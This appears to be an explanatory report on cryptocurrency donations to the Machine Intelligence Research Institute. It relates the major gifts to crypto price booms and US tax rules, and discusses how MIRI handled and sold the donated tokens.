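# Cryptocurrency donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

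## What is MIRI, and why do crypto booms produce donations?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence. Several of its largest gifts came from people who had made money in cryptocurrency, especially in 2017 and 2021, when the prices of bitcoin and similar assets multiplied within months. Prices and US tax law explain much of the timing of such gifts, but much less about why donors choose MIRI over a hospital or a university.

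Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim, according to MIRI's own history, was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which is nearly the opposite of its aim today. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, now called alignment. Between 2006 and 2012 he also wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. LessWrong, the discussion site at the centre of the rationalist community, grew out of those posts. The institute took its present name in 2013.

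For the next several years MIRI worked mainly on mathematical problems that its researchers thought basic to alignment, and in 2017 it added a more engineering-heavy line of research. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own work, or anyone's, would succeed in time. From about 2022 the institute shifted from technical research towards public warning and policy. One team now addresses the public, and another works out how governments could monitor the chips that AI developers use and how they could enforce a halt.

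MIRI's central claim is that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The sentence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. MIRI (2025) repeated it in a fundraising appeal later that year and added that it was not hyperbole. Part of the reasoning is that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers train a system on large amounts of data until it performs well, rather than writing its aims line by line, and MIRI believes nobody can ensure that the resulting system will want what its makers intended. MIRI thinks the outcome can still be avoided, since superintelligence does not exist yet and governments could prevent it. It asks for all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

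A person who accepts this claim has a very strong reason to give, but that reason is no stronger in a year when the price of ether triples, so belief alone cannot explain why gifts cluster in boom years. MIRI is also small enough that one gift of several million dollars could cover most of a year's spending, which ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2024.

### Tokens and paper wealth

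A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many computers keep copies of it and follow the same procedure to agree on new entries, so no bank or company has to maintain it. A token is a unit of value in such a record. Its owner holds a secret key, in effect a very long number, and anyone who has the key can sign a transfer of the token to someone else. People mostly hold Bitcoin (BTC), the oldest well-known token, or pay with it.

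Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs. Developers use it to build services for borrowing, lending and trading, and users pay for these operations in its own currency, ether (ETH). Users of one such service, MakerDAO, lock up tokens as security and borrow a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a price of one dollar. Holders of another token, MKR, vote on loan terms, such as fees and the kinds of security accepted. MKR is a little like a voting share in a lender, and its price depends on traders' expectations of how much business MakerDAO will do.

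Ether first went on sale in 2014 at 31 cents, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who spent $3,100 on 10,000 ether in that sale and kept it would have held about $80,000 worth at the start of 2017, almost $14 million by the middle of January 2018, about $840,000 eleven months later, and nearly $49 million in November 2021. This wealth is only on paper until the owner sells the tokens. But the owner did not need to be rich or work in finance to get it, only to be curious enough about an odd piece of software to buy some ether in 2014, and then not sell.

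### Prices from 2013 to 2026

Bitcoin has gone through four large booms since 2013, and after each it lost more than half its value. Ether has existed for three of them.

| Date | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 (peak) | above $1,100 | not yet on sale |
| January 2015 (low) | about $170 | not yet trading |
| Start of 2017 | about $1,000 | about $8 |
| December 2017 to January 2018 (peak) | $19,783 | $1,396 |
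| December 2018 (low) | about $3,100 | $84 |
| November 2021 (peak) | about $67,600 | $4,878 |
| June 2022 (slump) | below $20,000 | below $1,000 |
| August to October 2025 (peak) | $126,198 | $4,954 |
| Turn of 2025 to 2026 | $88,643 | $2,967 |
| 5 December 2026 | $43,230 | $1,323 |

Each exchange is a separate market, so published peak prices differ by a few percent between sources, but these differences are trivial compared with the price swings. Official Data, a site that compiles price histories, puts ether at around $8 at the start of 2017, and Convextrade's *Ethereum in 2018* dates the high to 13 January 2018 and the low to 14 December. By these figures, ether rose about 175-fold in just over twelve months, then lost 94 percent of its value over the next eleven months.

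The 2021 boom was proportionally smaller but far larger in dollars. Ether had gained 273 percent in the first four months of the year when *Ethereum hits a record* (Morris, 2021) reported a price of $2,800. It peaked in November (The Block, 2025, *Ethereum hits fresh all-time high amid wider market rally*). Prices fell through most of 2022, when several large crypto lenders and the exchange FTX went bankrupt.

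During the recovery of 2024 and 2025, bitcoin rose to nearly double its 2021 peak, while ether beat its old record by less than 2 percent. Bitcoin set its new record in October 2025, and *2025 Ethereum Return* (PK, 2026) dates ether's to 24 August 2025. People whose wealth was in ether were therefore hardly richer at the top of this boom than at the top of the last one. This is relevant to MIRI because it received its largest direct crypto gifts in ether and MKR.

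Prices have since fallen sharply. Bitcoin began 2026 at $88,643, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Coinbase Bitcoin (CBBTCUSD)*. It lost 23 percent in November alone, its steepest monthly fall since June 2022, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrencies tumble as Bitcoin falls below $52,000* (2026). In early December, US security agencies warned that discoveries by AI companies, combined with advances in quantum computing, could threaten some of the encryption that blockchains depend on. Traders sold even though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread danger, and an analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) also pointed to expected rises in US interest rates. By the evening of 5 December, bitcoin had lost another tenth of its price in a day and ether 13 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec.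 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026).

### What a boom does to giving

The plainest link between prices and gifts is that the same number of tokens is worth more when prices are high. A donor who gave 1,000 ether at the peak of January 2018 gave $1.4 million, while the same 1,000 ether would have been worth $84,000 that December. Our early buyer could have given in either month, since even at the bottom the ether was worth more than 250 times its purchase price. But someone who wants to make a large gift can give far more at the peak. Holders also have an ordinary reason to part with tokens then, because a fortune in one volatile asset may not last.

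US tax law also encourages these donations. Since 2014, the IRS, the federal tax authority, has treated cryptocurrency as property, like shares or land. Someone who sells property for more than it cost owes tax on the gain, but someone who gives it to a charity does not and, after holding it for more than a year, can generally deduct its full market value from taxable income. The IRS's published answers cover transactions before 2025, but Mondaq's *Crypto for charity*, a more recent legal guide, gives the same rule.

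Suppose a holder paid $310 for 1,000 ether, and ether now trades at $1,000. Selling would produce a gain of almost $1 million. At 20 percent, the top federal rate on long-term gains (a smaller surtax may also apply), the tax is about $200,000, which leaves $800,000 to donate. If the holder donates the ether directly, the charity can sell it tax-free and keep the full $1 million, and the donor can deduct the same amount. The advantage depends on how much the price has risen, so it is greatest after a boom for people who bought before it. Tokens that cost $900 and now sell for $1,000 have little gain to tax.

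Because of the condition on holding time, someone who bought ether in June 2017 and donated it that December could deduct no more than the purchase price. Charles Schwab's *The Ins and Outs of Cryptocurrency Donations* puts the cap on the market-value deduction at 30 percent of the donor's adjusted gross income, though donors can use any excess over the next five years. Journal of Accountancy's *Qualified appraisal required for charitable contributions of cryptoassets* explains that donors need a professional appraisal for deductions above $5,000. Because of the income cap, a person with a fortune in unsold tokens and a modest salary can use little of the deduction. Selling tokens creates income, so the deduction is worth most to a holder who sells some and gives some in the same year.

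None of this makes giving profitable. The holder in the example could have sold and kept $800,000, whereas a $1 million deduction saves at most $370,000 at the top income tax rate of 37 percent, in force from 2018 to 2025. A donor who pays no US tax gains nothing from the rule. The same deduction is available for a gift to any qualifying charity, so tax can help explain why a donor gave tokens, and in which year, but not why the donor chose MIRI.

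Donations to Fidelity Charitable illustrate the general pattern. Fidelity Charitable is a US charity that runs donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors contribute assets, take the tax deduction immediately, and recommend grants to other charities later. *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says* (Roberts, 2018) reports that its donors contributed about $7 million in cryptocurrency in 2016 and nearly $70 million in 2017. Bitcoin's price rose almost twentyfold during 2017, so donors did not necessarily give more tokens than the year before. If most of the gifts came in the last weeks of the year, they may have given fewer.

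Donations surged again in the boom of 2021. Fidelity Charitable's 2022 Giving Report put crypto contributions for 2021 at about $331 million, up from about $28 million in 2020. Ether rose roughly fivefold during 2021 and bitcoin by much less, so higher prices explain part of that jump but probably not all of it. Prices explain even less of the jump in 2024, when contributions reached $786 million, 14 times the 2023 total (which was therefore around $56 million), according to Fidelity's *2025 Giving Report* (2025). Bitcoin only about doubled over 2024 and ether gained less, so donors must have given far more tokens, though a handful of enormous gifts could account for much of the increase. In 2025, prices reached a record but contributions fell to $326 million, according to Fidelity Charitable's *2026 Giving Report* (2026). Bitcoin ended that year slightly below where it had started. These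 figures are weak evidence that gifts respond more to a steep climb in price than to a high price, since there are only three or four data points. The Giving Block, a company that processes crypto donations for charities, however, had its best year in 2025, with more than $100 million, according to NonProfit PRO's *Crypto Giving Hits $100M*.

Fidelity Charitable counts $1.6 billion in crypto contributions since 2015. About nine tenths of that came in just three years: 2021, 2024 and 2025.

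Fidelity Charitable counts these sums when tokens enter donors' accounts, but charities may receive the money much later. On average, 42 percent of a contribution goes out as grants within a year and 73 percent within five. A contribution made at the market's peak may therefore reach a charity as dollars during a slump, and the charity's books may show only a grant from a fund, not that the money began as cryptocurrency. Fidelity Charitable's figures exclude tokens that holders send directly to charities.

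## Who gave cryptocurrency to MIRI, and how much of its income was it?

MIRI took in about $59 million in donations between 2013 and 2024, and about $24 million of that, or two fifths, was in cryptocurrency. Five sixths of the cryptocurrency money came from two gifts that MIRI announced together in May 2021, and most of the rest came in 2017. MIRI has published no cryptocurrency figure for several other years, so the true cryptocurrency total is probably a little higher.

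The answer also depends on whether one counts direct crypto gifts, which donors make in tokens, or all gifts from crypto-linked donors, whose wealth came largely from cryptocurrency. Most of MIRI's big crypto gifts fit both descriptions, but some fit only one. In 2017 three professional poker players gave bitcoin, and in 2018 an ether investor gave $1 million through a Canadian fund, which seems to have passed it on as ordinary money.

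### The gifts from 2013 to 2026

| Date | Donor | Form | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Jed McCaleb | XRP | about $500,000 |
| 30 May 2017 | Anonymous ether investor | ether | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | ether | $763,970 |
| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | bitcoin | $367,575 |
| December 2017 | Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | bitcoin | $295,899 |
| December 2017 | Marius van Voorden | bitcoin | $59,251 |
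| 2018 | "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", Canada | through a Canadian fund | $1.02 million |
| May 2021 | Anonymous crypto investor | 3,001 MKR | $15,592,829 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | 1,050 ether | $4,378,159 |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous, probably an ether investor | not published | $2.9 million |

Jed McCaleb founded Mt. Gox, the first exchange where people could trade bitcoin for dollars, and later created Ripple, a payment network whose token is XRP. In late 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked him for advice about accepting XRP, and McCaleb said he had been thinking of giving MIRI some. According to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, the tokens he gave were worth roughly $500,000 at the time, which made this the largest single gift MIRI had received. The figure is approximate because XRP's price was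 moving and MIRI did not sell everything at once. MIRI's 2014 tax filing, as reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, gives the figure some support. It lists $512,105 of "other securities" at the start of that year and $13,996 at the end. MIRI did not name the asset on that line, but it was most likely XRP.

The next large gift on record came more than three years later, on 30 May 2017, when an ether investor who has stayed anonymous gave $1.01 million in ether. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) describes the gift as a surprise. It was twice the size of McCaleb's. MIRI counted it as support from abroad in its review of the year, so the US tax advantage of donating tokens probably had little influence on the decision to give.

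MIRI's fundraiser that December coincided with bitcoin's peak and ended two weeks before ether's. MIRI reported afterwards that it had raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, 66 percent of it in cryptocurrency. The largest gift, ether worth $763,970, came near the end of the month from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum. (MIRI's later review of the year gives $764,970, so one of the two figures is presumably a typing error.) Smith and the two Crowleys, the poker players, had promised to match donations to MIRI and nine other organisations. Donations to MIRI reached its $300,000 matching cap within two weeks, and they paid the match in bitcoin.

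Cryptocurrency made up 66 percent of the fundraiser, or about $1.65 million. The named December gifts account for just under $1.5 million of that, which leaves some $165,000 from people who gave smaller amounts of crypto. A handful of people therefore supplied nine tenths of the crypto money, even in this unusually broad campaign.

In the summer of 2018 MIRI announced a $1.02 million donation from someone in Canada it called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". The donor gave through Rethink Charity Forward, which had recently set up a fund so that Canadian supporters of MIRI could get tax relief. It is unclear whether the donor gave the fund ether or dollars. MIRI itself almost certainly did not receive tokens, because the 2018 filing that Siviq reproduces lists only $208,943 in total non-cash gifts, about a fifth of this donation.

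People who held smaller amounts of ether kept giving as prices fell. In November 2018, MIRI and 17 other nonprofits took part in an ether matching campaign run by WeTrust, a blockchain project. The matching formula, which Buterin had devised with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, gave great weight to the number of separate donors. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations and the runner-up 22, so MIRI got more than 91 percent of the matching pool. In all, MIRI received ether worth a little over $31,000 from the campaign, according to its *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). Cryptocurrency holders gave about $57,000 to that winter's fundraiser, down from $1.65 million a year earlier. Their gifts made up about 6 percent of the $951,817 raised.

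The May 2021 gifts were much larger. A long-time supporter gave 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. That was about twice MIRI's previous largest contribution, a 2020 grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. MIRI had not expected Buterin's gift of 1,050 ether, worth about $4,170 each. The day after he gave it, MIRI announced both gifts in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*.

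After that, direct gifts nearly stopped. MIRI received tokens worth $9,582 in 2023 and $9,998 in 2024, according to its *Financial Statements* (2025). Its *Financial Statements* for 2025, a year when both bitcoin and ether set price records, put the figure at $118,510. The next large sum came in early 2026, after an anonymous donor contacted MIRI in January and offered $2.9 million to bring its December fundraiser up to the $6 million goal, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

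MIRI's published record has gaps. For example, at the end of 2025 MIRI held 979,542 lumens, the tokens of the Stellar payment network, which were worth $126,085 when it received them. MIRI has not published who gave them or when. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Buterin's lifetime total as $5,411,216, about $270,000 more than his two known gifts. McCaleb's total is $773,137, and he appears among donors who have given at least $500 in the past five years, so the XRP was not his only gift. The list also includes $132,226 from Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to the failed exchange FTX. None of these sums would change the overall picture much.

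### Which anonymous donor gave twice?

MIRI has published conflicting accounts of the MKR donor's earlier gift. When it announced the MKR gift in 2021, it wrote that the same person had given the $1.01 million in ether in 2017. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, a page that lists donors of at least $500,000, now has separate entries for "An anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2018 and 2021" and "A different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2017". If the page is right, the MKR donor's earlier gift was the $1.02 million from Canada.

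The later account is more likely to be correct. Two anonymous ether investors had given almost identical sums about a year apart, and whoever wrote the 2021 announcement could easily have mixed them up. MIRI was using the new wording by November 2024 and kept it when it revised the list in 2026. The word "different" also looks deliberate, as if someone had checked. However, the staff who wrote the announcement had just dealt with the donor, and MIRI has not explained the change or corrected the old post.

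The difference between the two versions hardly affects the totals. One person gave either $16.60 million or $16.61 million, and another gave $1.02 million or $1.01 million. But it does affect when MIRI's largest donor started giving. In one version, the donor first gave in May 2017, during a steep rise in prices. In the other, the first known gift came in 2018, when ether had already lost much of its value. Because the date of the first gift is in doubt, it can't firmly support a claim that this donor gave because of a boom or in spite of a slump.

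The page also lists an anonymous ether investor who gave in 2026 and whom MIRI again calls "different" from the 2018 and 2021 donor. This is very probably the person who gave the $2.9 million, although MIRI did not mention cryptocurrency when it announced that gift. MIRI has announced no other large anonymous donation in 2026. The investor's place on the list also fits a gift of that size, because the donors whose amounts are known appear from largest to smallest, with one exception, and the investor is between Buterin, at $5.4 million, and Jaan Tallinn, at $1.6 million.

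Some doubt remains because the page is incomplete. It omits $10 million that Moskovitz gave in early 2026 and more than $3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme whose main funder is Tallinn. MIRI could also have left out the $2.9 million donor, and the ether investor it lists could be someone else who gave later in the year. Even if they are the same person, the gift may have been in dollars rather than ether, as MIRI has not published its form.

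### Crypto's share of each year's donations

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the contributions MIRI received in each year up to 2024, as MIRI reported them to the tax authorities. These figures include grants from foundations but not investment income. The 2025 figure is the sum of contributions and grants in MIRI's audited accounts.

| Year | Contributions | Crypto share | Basis |
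|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | 33% | MIRI's count, McCaleb's gift only |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | unknown | |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | unknown | |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | unknown | |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | 42% | MIRI's count, probably a little low |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | at least 18% | counts the gift from Canada |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | unknown | |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | unknown | |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | at least 77% | the two gifts of May |
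| 2022 | $1,598,557 | unknown | |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | 0.8% | audited accounts |
| 2024 | $595,907 | 1.7% | audited accounts |
| 2025 | $2,289,956 | 5.2% | audited accounts |

The share for 2013 is approximate. A third of the contributions in the tax filing is about $440,000, while a gift of $500,000 would have been 38 percent of them. The gap may exist because MIRI's internal count of donations differs slightly from its official one. In 2014 MIRI also switched from cash accounting, where income counts when the money arrives, to accrual accounting, where it can count as soon as a donor commits to giving it, so figures from before and after the switch are not strictly comparable.

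MIRI's figure of 42 percent for 2017 seems to cover only the four largest crypto gifts. Those add up to $2.44 million, or 41.7 percent of the $5.85 million MIRI counted for the year. But van Voorden and others also gave crypto. Adding the May gift to 66 percent of the December fundraiser gives about $2.66 million, or 45 percent. Some of the December money may have arrived in January, so the actual share could be anywhere between 42 and 45 percent.

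The 2018 figure depends heavily on whether the gift from Canada counts. Without it, direct crypto gifts were probably 3 percent of contributions or less, which is the better measure of how much crypto MIRI had to handle. The most likely place for tokens in that year's tax filing is the 135 gifts of "miscellaneous securities", worth $189,003 in total. With the gift from Canada included, between 18 and 22 percent of contributions came from fortunes made in crypto.

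The two May gifts made up $19.97 million of MIRI's $25.77 million total for 2021. That total is inflated because MIRI counted the whole MKR gift as income that year, although the donor had limited how much of it MIRI could spend annually. The other $5.8 million may include part of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. That grant was larger than all the contributions MIRI reported for 2020, so MIRI must have recorded some of it in another year.

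MIRI may have received cryptocurrency even in the years for which the share is unknown. It was accepting bitcoin by 2013 and has written in its accounts that it regularly receives donations in cryptocurrency. Still, large undisclosed gifts are unlikely in some of these years. For 2014, MIRI reported a single non-cash gift, worth $104,822, or 8 percent of contributions. In the December 2019 fundraiser, which raised $601,120, nobody gave more than $100,000, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. Less evidence is available for 2020 and 2022.

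MIRI's reliance on crypto looks very uneven. The two gifts of May 2021 made up a third of everything donors gave from 2013 to 2024. Excluding 2021, the known crypto gifts come to about $4 million out of $33 million, or 12 percent. A single decision by the MKR donor therefore raised crypto's share of MIRI's income from a modest part to two fifths.

### How the largest donors compare

Totals by donor are harder to establish than totals by year. MIRI's public list of contributors, last updated on 30 April 2026, covers people and organisations that have given at least $5,000 and want recognition. It leaves out anonymous donors, including the largest donor. Its totals also include what MIRI calls "matching funds leveraged". If a supporter gives $10,000 and a matching pool adds $10,000, MIRI may credit the supporter with $20,000. Adding up the list may therefore count some matching money twice,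 once for the supporter and once for the funder behind the pool.

With that caution, the main crypto-linked donors have given roughly $27 million. The anonymous gifts of 2017, 2018 and 2021 make up $17.6 million, and Buterin has given $5.4 million in total. The sum also includes $2.9 million given in 2026, on the assumption that the donor was the ether investor. McCaleb, Calderon, van Voorden and Alameda Research gave the remaining $1.3 million. MIRI has not published how Calderon or van Voorden made their money, so they may not strictly be crypto-linked, but together they gave less than half a million dollars. The sum excludes the poker players.

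About $23 million reached MIRI directly in tokens, including the poker players' bitcoin. It came from fewer than ten large donors.

Open Philanthropy's total on the same list is $15.9 million. It awarded MIRI $3.75 million in October 2017, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and MIRI received the first $1.25 million that year. Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019 and the $7.7 million grant in 2020. By June 2022 its total was almost $15 million, according to the EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Only about $1 million of the $15.9 million has come since then. The total therefore cannot include the $10 million from Moskovitz in 2026, which has to be added separately.

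By the end of 2025, crypto-linked donors had given MIRI about $24 million and Open Philanthropy had given about $16 million. Including gifts from early 2026, crypto-linked donors have given about $27 million, and Moskovitz and Tuna have given about $26 million, directly or through Open Philanthropy. Because the public totals include matching funds, the two groups are close to tied. MIRI's largest donor could fairly be called a crypto investor, but it would be an exaggeration to say that crypto pays for MIRI.

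Several other funders on the list pass on money from elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from many people in effective altruism, has given MIRI $788,994, and the Future of Life Institute has given $412,252. Some of that money may have started out as crypto, but we can't tell from MIRI's accounts. We can learn more about the source of Jaan Tallinn's money.

### Jaan Tallinn's crypto holdings and his pledge

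Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and later invested in technology companies, including the AI company DeepMind. MIRI's list shows $1,631,447 from him personally, $3,372,000 from SFF, and $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on risks to humanity's survival and has received much of its money from Tallinn. The total of $6.1 million is an upper limit on how much of this money came from him, since both organisations have other donors. It is well documented that SFF's money is largely his. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) described the $200,000 SFF budget he had received to distribute to charities as money that Tallinn was giving him.

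Tallinn made his fortune outside crypto, then moved much of it there. He told Fortune that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency (Kahn, 2020, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*). He was explaining why he had donated 350 ether and 50 bitcoin to Faculty, a London AI company, instead of selling them first and paying capital gains tax. Another business publication had estimated his net worth at $900 million in 2019. If that was about right, he held more than $450 million in tokens before the 2021 boom, though this figure combines a journalist's estimate with his own loose statement. That statement is also six years old, and he may have sold many of his tokens since.

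Whether he counts as a crypto-linked donor depends partly on the definition. He was rich before he owned any tokens, but he held most of his wealth in crypto in late 2020 and probably made a great deal from it over the following year. Counting him and the two organisations in full would raise the crypto-linked total from $27 million to about $33 million.

Tallinn also tied his giving to the price of ether. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to funding grants each year from 2020 to 2024, with an annual total of at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. Only grants to organisations that do the work themselves were meant to count, not grants to funds that pass the money on.

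The formula is conservative because it uses the year's lowest ether price. When ether climbs through a year, the low comes near the beginning, so the rise adds almost nothing to that year's commitment. At the 2021 peak, 20,000 ether would have been worth nearly $98 million, but *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* gives the commitment as $14.4 million, based on that year's low of $718.11. A fall in price lowers the commitment immediately. In June 2022 ether dropped below $1,000, which cut that year's minimum commitment to less than $20 million.

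Tallinn gave more than the formula required. In 2021 he made $22 million in grants, though up to $1.9 million of this went to funds that regrant. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that for 2024, when ether's low was $2,100, he owed $42 million and gave $51 million. His giving more than doubled over those three years, while the minimum nearly tripled. He had chosen in advance to let the price of ether set that minimum, but he was free to exceed it, so these figures do not prove that the price drove his giving.

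None of this was promised to MIRI. Tallinn and the two organisations have given MIRI $6.1 million in total, about an eighth of what Tallinn gave to charities in 2024 alone. The price of ether can still affect MIRI, even when the money arrives as an ordinary grant, because it affects how much Tallinn can comfortably put into SFF.

The pledge ended with 2024, but Tallinn kept giving and promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 grant round. So many applicants were competing for SFF's money that SFF tried to make them raise funds more widely, which Tallinn described as an experiment. That year SFF offered MIRI $1.6 million if other donors gave as much. They reached that amount in the last days of December, and SFF's match made up almost half of the $3.4 million raised by the fundraiser.

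## What could go wrong with a gift of cryptocurrency?

The two main risks of a large crypto gift are that the price collapses before the charity sells, and that the donor gets into legal trouble. MIRI has faced both without serious harm. It sold its largest gift before the price collapsed. When US prosecutors charged a crypto entrepreneur who was supposed to fund part of a large grant, other donors covered his share.

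### From wallet to bank account

A donor gives tokens by signing a transfer to an address that the charity controls. Nobody can reverse the transfer, so a mistake in the address can lose the gift for good. While the charity holds the tokens, anyone who obtains its secret key can take them. The charity sells the tokens, usually through an exchange or a broker, and moves the dollars to its bank. It could still lose money if the bank fails, because US deposit insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

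MIRI records donated tokens as a donation at their market value on the day it receives them, and records any later gain or loss separately. If a donor gives ether worth $10,000 on a Monday and MIRI sells it that Thursday for $9,000, the accounts will show a $10,000 donation and a $1,000 loss. MIRI gets only $9,000 from the sale, but a US donor who qualifies for the full deduction can still deduct $10,000.

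The value of a gift when it arrives can differ from the money the charity ends up with. For the MKR gift of May 2021, MIRI published what it got from the sale, but for Vitalik Buterin's ether it published only the value on arrival, $4.4 million. Ether lost more than half its value within two weeks, then reached a new record in November. MIRI may have received much less than $4.4 million, or somewhat more.

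MIRI had almost certainly sold the ether by the end of 2021. Intellispect, a site that reproduces nonprofits' tax filings, shows that MIRI held $126,637 of "other securities" at that point, far too little to include $4 million of ether. A year later, its tokens had exactly the same total value on its books, and they consisted of lumens and a tiny amount of XRP.

MIRI must also value the tokens it still holds at the end of a year. Until 2025, it kept them at their value on the day of the gift, writing them down if it judged that they had lost value but never writing them up. In January 2025 it adopted a new US accounting standard, which requires it to use the current market price and to report the change since the last accounts as a gain or loss.

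MIRI had listed its lumens at $126,085 for years. When the accounting rule changed, it added $201,261 to the value of its tokens, nearly all of it for the lumens, since its only other token was a stablecoin. The lumens were therefore worth about $327,000 at the start of 2025. By the end of the year they had fallen 40 percent to $196,383, which was still 56 percent more than when MIRI received them. The year's loss on paper was larger than the value of all the tokens people gave MIRI that year. Under the old rule, MIRI's accounts would have shown neither the earlier rise nor the fall.

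### Selling quickly or holding on

MIRI's audit reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain no policy on when to sell donated tokens. They explain how MIRI values tokens and say that it puts spare cash into liquid investments, including money market accounts and shares.

MIRI's recent habits are clearer, and it seems to sell most tokens within months, if not days. An exception is its lumens, which it has held since at least 2021 without explaining why. The figures in MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024) are consistent only if it sold everything it received in 2023 within the year, along with the last of its XRP. In 2024 it received only Tether, a stablecoin with little price risk, and still held it at the end of the year. In 2025 it sold tokens for $127,659, at a total loss of $751.

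Luke Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that MIRI was converting some of Jed McCaleb's XRP to dollars and some to bitcoin, and "keeping a significant chunk in XRP as an investment". Only the dollars were safe from a crypto slump. MIRI was also selling XRP to its own supporters, partly to help the Ripple network grow. Promoting a donor's payment network is an unusual aim for a charity managing its money.

This experiment seems to have been short. In the balance sheet that Siviq reproduces, the holding that was most likely XRP shrank by 97 percent during 2014. MIRI had $552 of XRP on its books in 2022, but this probably came from a later gift. XRP from 2013 would have sold for many times its recorded value, but MIRI gained a total of $210 on tokens in 2023, the year it sold the last of its XRP.

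With hindsight, MIRI sold McCaleb's gift far too early. XRP was worth about two cents when CoinDesk reported the gift, and it passed $3 in January 2018. If MIRI had kept $10,000 of XRP over that period, it would have grown to more than $1.5 million. This is the best argument for holding tokens, but a large gain like this requires picking the right token and selling near the top. In 2014 there was no good way to know that XRP would do so well, and many other tokens from those years are now close to worthless.

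MIRI sold the MKR after receiving it but has not published the exact dates. The sale was probably harder than selling the same value of ether or bitcoin. Only about a million MKR existed, so the gift was around 0.3 percent of the total, and a large sale in a small market can push the price down before it is complete. A charity that sells quickly to avoid a fall in price may therefore cause a small one. Spreading the sale over days or weeks reduces that problem but leaves more time for the whole market to move.

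The donor had limited how much MIRI could spend each year through 2024, so MIRI could have kept most of the MKR for several years without changing its budget. But the limits were in dollars, and the yearly amounts add up exactly to what MIRI got from the sale. Planning around a fixed number of dollars would have been awkward while holding a token whose price could halve in a month.

### What waiting would have cost

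The table shows roughly what the 3,001 MKR and 1,050 ether given in May 2021 would have been worth later if MIRI had kept them all. It uses rounded MKR prices and gives only an upper limit for 2025.

| Date | 1,050 ether | 3,001 MKR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $4.38 million | $15.59 million | $19.97 million |
| June 2022 (slump) | below $1.05 million | below $3 million | below $4.1 million |
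| End of 2022 | about $1.3 million | about $1.5 million | about $2.8 million |
| 24 August 2025 (ether's peak) | $5.20 million | below $7.8 million | below $13 million |

If MIRI had waited to sell, it would have lost about $17 million by the end of 2022, which is six sevenths of the value of the two gifts and more than three times what it spent that year. The loss would probably have forced MIRI to shrink or to look urgently for new donors, at a time when many crypto investors had also become much poorer.

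Even if MIRI had held the gifts until the top of the next boom, it would have been at least $7 million worse off. The ether would have gained about $820,000, or 19 percent, if MIRI had sold it on the best day in more than four years. That is about 4 percent a year, roughly the rate of US inflation over the same period. But MKR, which made up more than three quarters of the combined gifts, was still at less than half the price MIRI had received.

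Holding the ether for another year would have been even worse. At the price on 5 December 2026, the 1,050 ether was worth about $1.39 million, less than a third of its value when Buterin gave it.

The comparison makes holding look a little worse than it would have been, because MIRI would have had to sell some tokens every few months to pay its staff. Sales in the autumn of 2021, when ether was near its record price, would have reduced the loss. But MIRI couldn't have waited for a better price each time, so it would also have sold some tokens near the bottom in 2022.

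Selling the cryptocurrency didn't remove all the risk, because MIRI put much of its money into shares, which were worth about $12 million at the end of 2021. In 2022 it recorded an unrealised loss of $2.43 million on its investments, about a fifth of their value. Ether fell further, losing more than two thirds of its value that year.

A charity with many crypto donors has an extra reason to sell, because its donors become poorer when its tokens lose value. Crypto gifts to MIRI's winter fundraiser nearly vanished between 2017 and 2018. If MIRI had also kept its reserves in tokens, its savings and income would have collapsed together. A donor who expects a token to keep rising can hold it and give it later, so MIRI doesn't need to make that bet for them.

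XRP and MKR are only two cases, and they had opposite results, so I wouldn't put much weight on either as a forecast. The main reason to sell quickly is that MIRI could do without a gain much more easily than it could absorb a loss.

### Two unexplained losses

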